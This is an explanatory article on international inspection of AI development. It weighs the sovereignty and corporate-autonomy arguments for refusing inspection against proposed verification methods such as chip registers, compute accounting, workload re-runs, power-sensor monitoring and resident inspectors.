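# International inspection of AI development and the sovereignty claims of states and companies

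## What is claimed when inspection is refused

International inspection of AI development would let people or instruments from outside a country check what its government and companies do with the computers that produce advanced AI systems. As of December 2026, no treaty provides for it. Those who want binding limits on AI argue that the limits are worth little if nobody can check them. Governments and companies that object say they have a right to run their own affairs, citing sovereignty or commercial freedom.

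Some of the calls for checks come from inside the industry. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He also urged democratic governments to attempt coordination with authoritarian ones, and warned that verifying compliance would be hard. Amodei wants slower progress but rejects a full stop. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research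 Institute, a US nonprofit, want much more. Their draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the draft because the parties would not trust each other.

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). His administration prefers arrangements with the companies. Six of them agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but an auditor whom a company picks and pays is not the same as an inspector sent by a foreign government or an international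 body. Agreements between governments may also come without any check. Trump and President Xi agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### Verification, inspection and compute

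Verification is any process by which one party checks whether another keeps to an agreed rule. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for states that assess one another's compliance with an agreement, but it applies equally well when the party being checked is a company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as increasing confidence that the other side follows the rules, typically because they would expose a violation. They rarely provide certainty.

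States can verify some things without anyone's permission by photographing one another's territory from satellites and gathering intelligence. Arms-control specialists call these methods national technical means. Satellite images can show a new data centre and the power lines that feed it, but not what its computers are calculating, so Harack and colleagues give unilateral methods only a limited role in AI agreements.

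Inspection is verification that needs access to the other party's sites, machines, records or staff. In the low-tech version that Scher and Thiergart describe, international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and put up security cameras so that nobody can remove a declared chip unnoticed. Other versions build the check into the hardware, which may make visits unnecessary but still requires the host's cooperation. A refusal therefore withholds information that outsiders have no other reliable way to get.

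Most proposals focus inspection on compute, meaning the specialised chips, and the calculations run on them, that developers use to train and operate AI models. Governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. In a training run, a developer feeds data through a model on many chips at once and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The size of a run is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The European Union's AI Act by default classes a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips, working without loss, would take just under twelve days. Size is only a proxy for danger, and Scher and Thiergart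 say they use it because the understanding of AI safety is too immature for anything better.

### Sovereignty, self-determination and corporate autonomy

Sovereignty is a state's legal authority over its territory, free of control by other states. Its core is set out in two provisions of the United Nations Charter. Article 2(1) founds the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, so a state without a single AI company has the same legal status as the United States. Article 2(7) gives the UN no authority to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures that the Security Council takes under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to peace. Article 2(7) restrains only the UN. The duty of states to keep out of one another's internal affairs comes mainly from customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states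 consistently do and accept as binding. By default, foreign inspectors therefore need a state's consent to enter, which a government normally gives by joining a treaty.

Self-determination is the claim of a people or group to decide its own affairs. The two international human rights covenants of 1966, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, have the same Article 1, under which all peoples may freely determine their political status and pursue their own development. This right belongs to peoples, not to governments or companies. A government that refuses inspectors in the name of self-determination therefore claims to speak for its people, which is open to doubt if the people had no say in the AI programme.

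Corporate autonomy is a company's claim to run its business and keep its secrets without outside control. Neither the Charter nor the covenants contain it. Companies base it on national law on property, trade secrets and official searches, and a legislature can change much of that law. A company's position also differs from a state's when the inspector comes from abroad. The company has no duty under a treaty that its home government has not joined, and if the government joins and passes a law to match, the company's dispute is with that government.

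Officials now often speak of "AI sovereignty", but they mostly mean something other than legal sovereignty. The Korea Times' *Who controls data controls the future* (2026) distinguishes three uses of the phrase: keeping citizens' data inside the country, owning the chips and data centres that process it, and setting the rules for AI systems at home instead of importing them. The first two concern what a country has, and a country that rents all its computing from foreigners keeps its full legal sovereignty. Rule-setting is closer to the legal idea. Many governments stressed sovereignty in this sense around the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, launched in September 2025. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, they wanted a part in making the rules. A government can make that demand and still welcome inspectors.

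### Three readings of a right to refuse

"We may refuse" can mean that no law requires the speaker to admit inspection, that forcing inspectors in would wrong somebody, or only that refusal is the sensible choice.

The legal claim depends on treaties, statutes and custom. A state that has not joined a treaty generally has no duties under it, so a lawyer can often settle the matter by checking which states signed which treaties.

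A moral right can exist even if the law doesn't recognize it or contradicts it. Someone can also have a moral right and be wrong to exercise it. A patient may refuse a treatment that would have saved her, and her doctor may think the decision foolish and still have no right to force the treatment on her. Similarly, one can accept that a state has a moral right to keep inspectors out and still blame its government for exercising it.

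The prudential claim is that inspection would put the state or company at a disadvantage, and many of the reasons on record are of this kind. Trump has warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, observes that states fear rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear competitors will learn the insights on which their lead depends. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, raises a similar worry that each added assurance to the other side may expose strategic information. These reasons are serious, but none establishes a right to refuse. The owner of a valuable secret has a motive to refuse inspection, and that motive is just as strong after the owner has agreed to inspection by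 treaty.

An invented case shows how the claims differ. Suppose a treaty admits inspectors to any data centre with more than 10,000 AI chips. Norland has not joined. Its defence ministry is training a model that, in the ministry's own tests, can break into hospital networks abroad, and the ministry has told nobody. Suden has joined, and its parliament has passed a law requiring companies to admit the inspectors. Halvard, a Sudenese company, is training a model that plans freight routes, and has discovered that one of the inspectors still works for its main competitor. Norland and Halvard both turn the inspectors away.

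Norland is within its legal rights, provided the Security Council has ordered nothing. Its moral claim looks much weaker, since patients in other countries bear the danger and have no say in the decision. Whether the refusal is prudent depends on the neighbours. If they only protest, Norland keeps its secret and loses little, but if they cut off its supply of chips, it may lose more than it would have through an inspection. Halvard has broken Suden's law, but its managers have a fair complaint, because nobody should have to show their work to a rival. That complaint would lapse if the inspector were not a rival. If Norland joined the treaty, it would lose its legal right to refuse, but the model, the danger to the hospitals and the value of the secret would stay the same.

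### Legal personality and moral standing

Halvard's complaint does not specify whether the company itself is wronged or only the people who own it and work there. Lawyers and philosophers use different concepts to decide who is wronged, and a claim about one concept does not carry over to the other.

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. States have it in international law and companies in national law, and it lets them own property, make binding agreements and appear in court. Someone or something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, and so can be wronged. Either can exist without the other. Slave-holding societies treated the people they enslaved largely as property in law, which did not lessen the wrong done to them. A shell company with no staff or business gains legal personality when it is registered, but that does not establish whether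 anyone could wrong the company itself, over and above its owners.

A legal right to refuse inspection requires only legal personality, so Norland has that right as a non-party whether or not states have moral standing. A prudential reason to refuse requires only an interest or aim. A moral right requires someone with moral standing, who could be the state or company itself or the individuals it acts for. If only individuals have moral standing, a moral right to refuse must rest on their interests, and individuals outside the state or company have interests that count too.

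### Four positions

Defenders of state refusal hold that a state may decline any inspection it has not accepted, and that others may not force it to submit. Defenders of company refusal hold that a company may keep its sites and secrets closed to international inspectors, subject to any valid limits in its own country's law. Advocates of inspection by agreement hold that inspections should require consent, and that states and companies have good reason to give it if the terms protect their secrets. Opponents of any opt-out hold that some AI development endangers everyone, so no state or company may exempt itself from the limits or the inspections.

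Harack advocates agreement and argues that computer code can confirm compliance without revealing anything else. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also look for arrangements that both governments could accept, and concede that finding them will take more research and testing. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for an international ban on superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* similarly proposes that a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

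Some of these positions are compatible. Someone who believes that states may refuse inspection can still advise a government to accept it, and will then agree with the advocates of an agreement on nearly every practical question. They disagree about a state that can build dangerous systems, refuses to join the agreement and continues development.

How one judges Norland depends on four questions. One is whether states and companies carry the moral weight of individuals. If they do, a forced inspection could wrong Norland itself, even if it left no Norlander worse off. Another is whether risk to outsiders limits the right to refuse. The patients' claim in the invented case depends on the answer, and so does the whole argument against opting out.

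Whether inspection can protect secrets matters mostly to whether refusal is prudent, because a state or company has much less reason to refuse an inspector who learns only the size of a training run. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Past refusals in nuclear and other arms control offer evidence on how refusing inspection harms the state that refuses, and on what its neighbours do when they cannot see inside.

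## How AI development could be verified

Inspectors need a rule to check against, and the most detailed proposal is the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and allow smaller runs without permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the ones they have published cannot be recalled.

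The draft also requires any group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared and monitored site. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

A small unmonitored group with 16 H100 chips can reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, in about 18 days, but needs about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which training is banned. A site with 10,000 chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. An H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at the draft's standard numerical precision, but real training wastes part of that, so these estimates assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, about 40 per cent of the maximum. MIRI's own figures for 16 chips are shorter, at 7.3 days and two years, because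 MIRI assumes 50 per cent use and a less precise number format that the chips process faster.

Other proposals set different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four give a figure for where a ban would start, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Even 10,000 chips would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a ban starting there would leave inspectors far fewer sites to check, but it would also allow much larger models.

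### Satellites, power use and sales records

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents need. Such a site has cooling towers or large chiller plants that are unusual on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure is based on one open analysis, whose software found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better.

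Satellites may well miss a thousand chips, which is a serious gap because that many would complete a banned training run in about 29 days. Electricity records help, but inspectors need the utility's cooperation to read them, and a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine.

Sales records account for more AI chips than pictures do. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, while its catalogue of large sites accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the rest, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who bought a chip does not show where it is or what it computes.

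Satellites can observe a state without its cooperation. MIRI's draft adds one obligation: parties must not interfere with one another's observation or deliberately conceal sites from it.

### Chip registers and location checks

A register starts with a declaration, and MIRI's draft would give each government 120 days to list every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, the number and type of chips, their serial numbers where available and the connections between them. Each government would then update its list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

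Monitors would add new chips to the register at the factory. That looks feasible because few firms make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to register, because a government could hide some by leaving them off its list.

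Inspectors can confirm on site that the listed chips are present, and may eventually be able to do so remotely. Servers at known locations would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds would prove that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and replies to several servers would narrow the area further. The chip would sign each reply with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart regard key extraction as the main security problem.

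Both kinds of check show where the declared chips are but not what they are used for. The owner has to disclose how much computing hardware it has, which competitors and foreign armed forces would like to know. A remote check might disclose only the chips' general location.

### Records of chip use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the data centre's operator to account for how the chips were used. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator logs the chips' work, inspectors test whether the log is true, and the operator then shows that the remaining unexplained hours of chip time are too few for a violation.

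On the assumption used above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a banned run would take up just under a tenth of them. Suppose inspectors confirm 95 per cent of the month's log. The remaining 5 per cent is 360,000 chip-hours, about half of what the run needs. After a second month with the same gap, the unexplained hours would be enough for the whole run, so inspectors have to carry the gaps forward instead of starting afresh each month.

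A log of computing use contains only what its keeper recorded, so it is weak evidence until someone checks its accuracy. Anyone who reads it can also see how a company divides its computing between research, products and customers.

### Re-running part of a declared workload

One way to check a developer's account of how it trained a model is to repeat part of the training. Developers save snapshots of a model as training proceeds. An inspector picks two successive snapshots and reruns the training between them, using the code and data the developer declared. If the result matches the second snapshot, the declaration for that stretch is probably true.

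*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for commercial customers to check their supplier's work by having the computation repeated. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the method accepts small discrepancies, which lets it run on ordinary equipment. The computation is repeated in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

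Random sampling detects extensive falsification more reliably than isolated falsification. If a developer has falsified half of 100 stretches of a training run and the inspector repeats five at random, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is about 97 per cent. If only one of the 100 is false, the chance is 5 per cent. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) therefore classes the replay of snapshots as needing little computation but only statistically reliable. Cryptographic proofs, which let anyone confirm a computation without trusting the hardware that performed it, give much stronger assurance but still take a lot of computation to produce.

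Re-running declared workloads cannot expose those the operator never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, also lists as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. Whoever repeats the work needs the developer's code, data and model, which are what the developer most wants to protect.

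### Monitoring hardware

Hardware that the operator cannot alter could provide evidence that does not depend on the operator's honesty. Baker and colleagues distinguish between security features inside the AI chip, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use.

Features inside the chip would give the fullest view, but the inspecting state has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and chips with weak security may need replacing. MIRI's draft treaty adopts an estimate that engineers need two to five years to develop features that could withstand attempts to defeat them by a competent state with much to lose from exposure. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in a separate secure processor beside each chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then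 fit it to existing chips.

A cruder method restricts the chips instead of monitoring them. Chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips using a finished model to answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Each group could still serve users, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the code. The method would stop working if someone found a way to train with much less communication.

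Among verification methods, sensors made the most measurable progress in 2026. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and took five-second recordings of its current. The chip trained 17 language models, ran them as it would for users, and did 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished these three activities with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training stands out mainly because of the brief step in which the chip updates the model's weights.

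The researchers then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but an extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a developer using them would need more chips or more time, either of which would make other checks more likely to succeed.

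How well a classifier of this kind works depends partly on which disguises its makers anticipated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that avoids this dependence by recording only the permitted work and flagging whatever looks different. On one H200 with a small model, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. Run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with sensors on 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

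The recordings of permitted work are also a weak point. If an operator tampers with them, the monitor can miss training without any sign of trouble, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely. Omissions are easier to notice, because the monitor raises false alarms almost constantly during any permitted work that was left out. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it, and these two experiments do not show how sensors would perform across thousands of chips working together.

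The operator's software controls the readings that a chip reports about itself and could falsify them, so inspectors would use their own probes. Someone would have to install and guard these probes, which Gargiulo and Kulp expect would probably require a continuous presence on site. A probe needs no access to code or data, but attackers have used signals similar to those it measures to recover parts of a model's design.

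Cable taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a group of chips. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data change, so inspectors could later check whether the operator's records match the actual traffic. The proposal does not address whether the declared work obeys the rules.

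### A jointly verified data centre

Re-running and cable taps depend on secret material that somebody still has to examine. Harack and colleagues suggest doing so in a data centre whose hardware and software both states have checked. An operator would submit its evidence, programs approved by both sides would test it, and only the answer would leave the building, such as whether a run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP. One of the schemes they expect to let states verify rules on large-scale computing combines this facility with simple recording devices in ordinary data centres.

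It is difficult to build a facility that two rivals both trust, because each will suspect the other of having hidden a backdoor in it. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can physically secure, which is easier than jointly guarding an ordinary data centre. Even a perfect facility can test only what operators bring to it, and using it requires a company to send its most valuable files to a building that a foreign government helped to equip.

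### Resident inspectors

Human inspectors can make up for some of the missing technology. MIRI's draft treaty would begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, because MIRI thinks owners could evade today's remote monitoring.

Inspectors are most involved in training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before such a run, the developer submits its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing. They may not remove data or storage devices, but the treaty's technical body can demand copies of the model. More sensitive sites, such as military or intelligence facilities, could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

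An inspector who walks past a rack of chips can check whether the chips are there, the seals are intact and the power is on, but needs sensors, logs or re-runs to work out what the chips are computing. Inspectors stationed permanently at declared sites also learn nothing about undeclared ones, so the draft provides for challenge inspections, which a country must admit within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. A challenge needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The other would know that its rival had refused, but would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

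If no method gives enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the same last resort, along with the alternative of showing the other side every workload. Switching the chips off is easy to verify and reveals very little, but the country loses the benefits of running even its existing models.

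### Staff interviews and whistleblowers

Some violations leave little trace in data centres. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient ways to train models, which a small team may be able to do with few chips. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher's home state could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to keep track of many of them, but millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

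Whistleblowers can report violations that no instrument would find, such as an undeclared site. The draft forbids retaliation against them, voids any contract that would stop them from reporting, and offers asylum to them and their families. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready for use because they need no new technology. The programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and a lack of reports from staff is weak evidence of compliance. Interviews have the same weakness because some people lie well.

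Interviews may also disclose more than sensors do, because a sensor's designer can fix in advance what it measures, whereas a nervous engineer may mention a military project or a trade secret unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors could instead search for evidence of research in the computing itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses reviewing training data and automatically screening everything that users ask AI systems and receive in reply. Such screening would expose the affairs of millions of users who have no part in AI development.

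### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues tried to judge the prospects for verification under unfavourable conditions. They assumed that developers could spread training across distant data centres with little loss, so small sites would matter too, and that better algorithms might rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. They also assumed that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to regulate that work in detail. A method that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions. They then assessed examples from five families of agreement.

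| Family of agreement | Example | Verifiable today (2025)? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Working towards a common international goal | Yes | Yes |
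| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the agreements that states could verify in 2025 are about sharing things. The political limits mean the sending state must be willing to tolerate the risk of misuse. A cap on training belongs with the rules for data centres.

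Baker and colleagues, also writing in July 2025, organise the methods into six layers: features inside chips, cable taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup. The value of that backup depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation. If those chances are independent, all six will miss it less than once in a thousand times. But taps and sensors may both depend on a trusted cluster to analyse their results, and a shared weakness of this kind would make it more likely that all six miss the same violation.

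MIRI's survey, by Scher and Thiergart, starts from what the parties to a treaty would want to know: where the chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether a safety test examined the right model. They disagree with Baker and colleagues about how many sites would have to be open to inspection. Baker and colleagues limit themselves to operations that use thousands of chips for several months, but Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

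The two largely agree on timing. Both say that the technical methods need years of work or substantial research, and that governments could use whistleblowers and interviews much sooner. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected researchers, because the field is small. Aaron Scher helped write both MIRI's survey and the Oxford study, and Miles Brundage helped write both the Oxford study and the six-layer paper. The six-layer paper has not had formal peer review.

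### Better algorithms and falling thresholds

FLOP measures the amount of computing used, and better algorithms achieve more with the same amount. MIRI's draft treaty cites a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²³ next year and 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen chips could then train it in 18 days, without exceeding the level at which monitoring begins. Training it on 16 chips today would take five years, so someone with only those chips would finish sooner by waiting two years for better methods, and could have an equally capable model about two and a half years from now.

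Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate the draft cites. Inspectors would have had little warning of that jump.

A treaty could respond by lowering its limits. The draft lets the head of its technical body change them immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the executive council must agree to any change lasting more than 30 days. If the same trend continued, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to one after two and a half years. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could still monitor declared chips and track new ones as limits fall, and that the search for hidden sites would fail first. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose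 slowing the trend by restricting research, which would make the treaty depend heavily on interviews, informants and intelligence.

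## The case that states may refuse inspection

Apart from satellites and spying, nearly every method of checking AI development needs the host government's cooperation. Governments have said much more about global AI rules than about inspection, so defenders of a state's right to refuse have to rely on speeches about those rules and on court judgments unrelated to computing.

### What American officials have rejected

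Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the UN's press summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. He preferred to rely on "the independence and sovereignty of nations", according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

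Kratsios (2026) gave a fuller reason in New Delhi five months later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that AI governance must serve "particular people, and so it must be local", and urged other governments to avoid international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". It is easy to call an agreement symbolic if nobody can check compliance, but letting foreigners check makes it easy to call the agreement a sacrifice of self-determination.

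At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. But he acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements" and said that "we have to be very careful in managing" them.

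None of these remarks mentions inspectors. Kratsios objected to control by international bodies, and that objection does not obviously apply to American and Chinese officials visiting each other's data centres. Trump's wording is broad enough to cover almost any binding limit, and inspection has little purpose without such a limit.

The administration cooperates with other governments when it likes the terms. It signed the New Delhi summit declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, and in November 2026 it agreed with nine partner countries to protect sensitive technology and supply chains. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in coordinating on cyberattacks and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating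 on ‘real-world harms’*. The hard line is also recent. CSIS notes that Washington endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, and a US-led resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024. A later president could reverse the policy without changing the country's legal rights.

### What Chinese officials have and have not said

Chinese officials also appeal to sovereignty, but they combine it with a call for global rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. President Xi's broader Global Governance Initiative of 2025 lists sovereign equality as its first principle. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for the UN to play the central role and for rules based on broad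 consensus. A year later the foreign ministry said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

China has also begun to build an institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026). The following month, a foreign ministry spokesman asked all sides to "respect digital sovereignty of all countries". He was defending the freedom to choose partners and suppliers, and did not mention inspection. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026), the ministry's coordinator for AI, asked in a passage about culture that AI respect the sovereignty of all countries.

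MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements to show China's willingness to coordinate, but none of them accepts or refuses foreign inspectors. In one, from July 2026, Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", without specifying who would do the monitoring or whether foreigners could take part. China's support for global rules does not imply that it would accept inspectors, since a government can want common rules that each state enforces at home. Its appeals to sovereignty do not imply that it would refuse them, because a state also exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty that admits inspectors.

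Two Chinese writers, neither of whom speaks for the government, have addressed the question more directly. After a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*. Jin thought that China wanted to keep its sovereignty and security free from external interference, and that military secrecy makes any such rules extremely hard to verify. Dong is more hopeful in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and discusses independent checks that would not expose a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or trade secrets.

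### The *Lotus* and *Nicaragua* judgments

The legal argument for refusal is stronger than the arguments made in speeches, and it starts with the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people on the Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that Turkey could do so only if a rule of international law permitted it, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In 1927 the judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

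The court reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own will, expressed in treaties or in generally accepted custom, and concluded that "[r]estrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." On this reasoning, anyone who claims that a state must open its AI data centres to inspection has to identify a treaty or custom that requires it, and the state can refuse without citing a rule of its own.

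Under the same judgment, a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Foreign officials who entered a data centre and demanded its records would be exercising such power. Even if customary law came to forbid some dangerous kind of AI training, they would still need permission to enter and inspect.

The ICJ took a similar view in a 1949 case over mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The British navy had then swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines as evidence before anyone could remove them. The court held Albania responsible for the deaths but also found that the sweep had violated its sovereignty. So a state may have the right to keep investigators out and still be liable for what they would have found.

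The same court addressed limits on weapons in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined its harbours, and it cited Nicaragua's military build-up as evidence of aggressive intent. The court declined to consider whether the build-up was excessive (paragraph 269). It held that international law contains no rules limiting a sovereign state's level of armaments except those the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to all states without exception.

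Defenders of refusal can point out that no general rule obliges a state to admit AI inspectors, and that a treaty binds only the states that join it. They can also argue that if a state may build as many missiles as it likes until it agrees to a limit, it should not need permission to train an AI model, which also has peaceful uses.

The last step is the weakest because paragraph 269 concerns how many arms a state has, while the worry about advanced AI is partly about what a system might do to other countries without anyone ordering it to. A separate rule requires states to take due care that activities on their territory do not seriously damage their neighbours, and that duty applies despite both judgments. Some lawyers also reject the reasoning in *Lotus*. Bruno Simma, then a judge of the ICJ, objected in 2010 to inferring that something is permitted merely because no rule prohibits it.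 International law might be deliberately silent, or simply undeveloped, on a technology that hardly existed when states made the rules.

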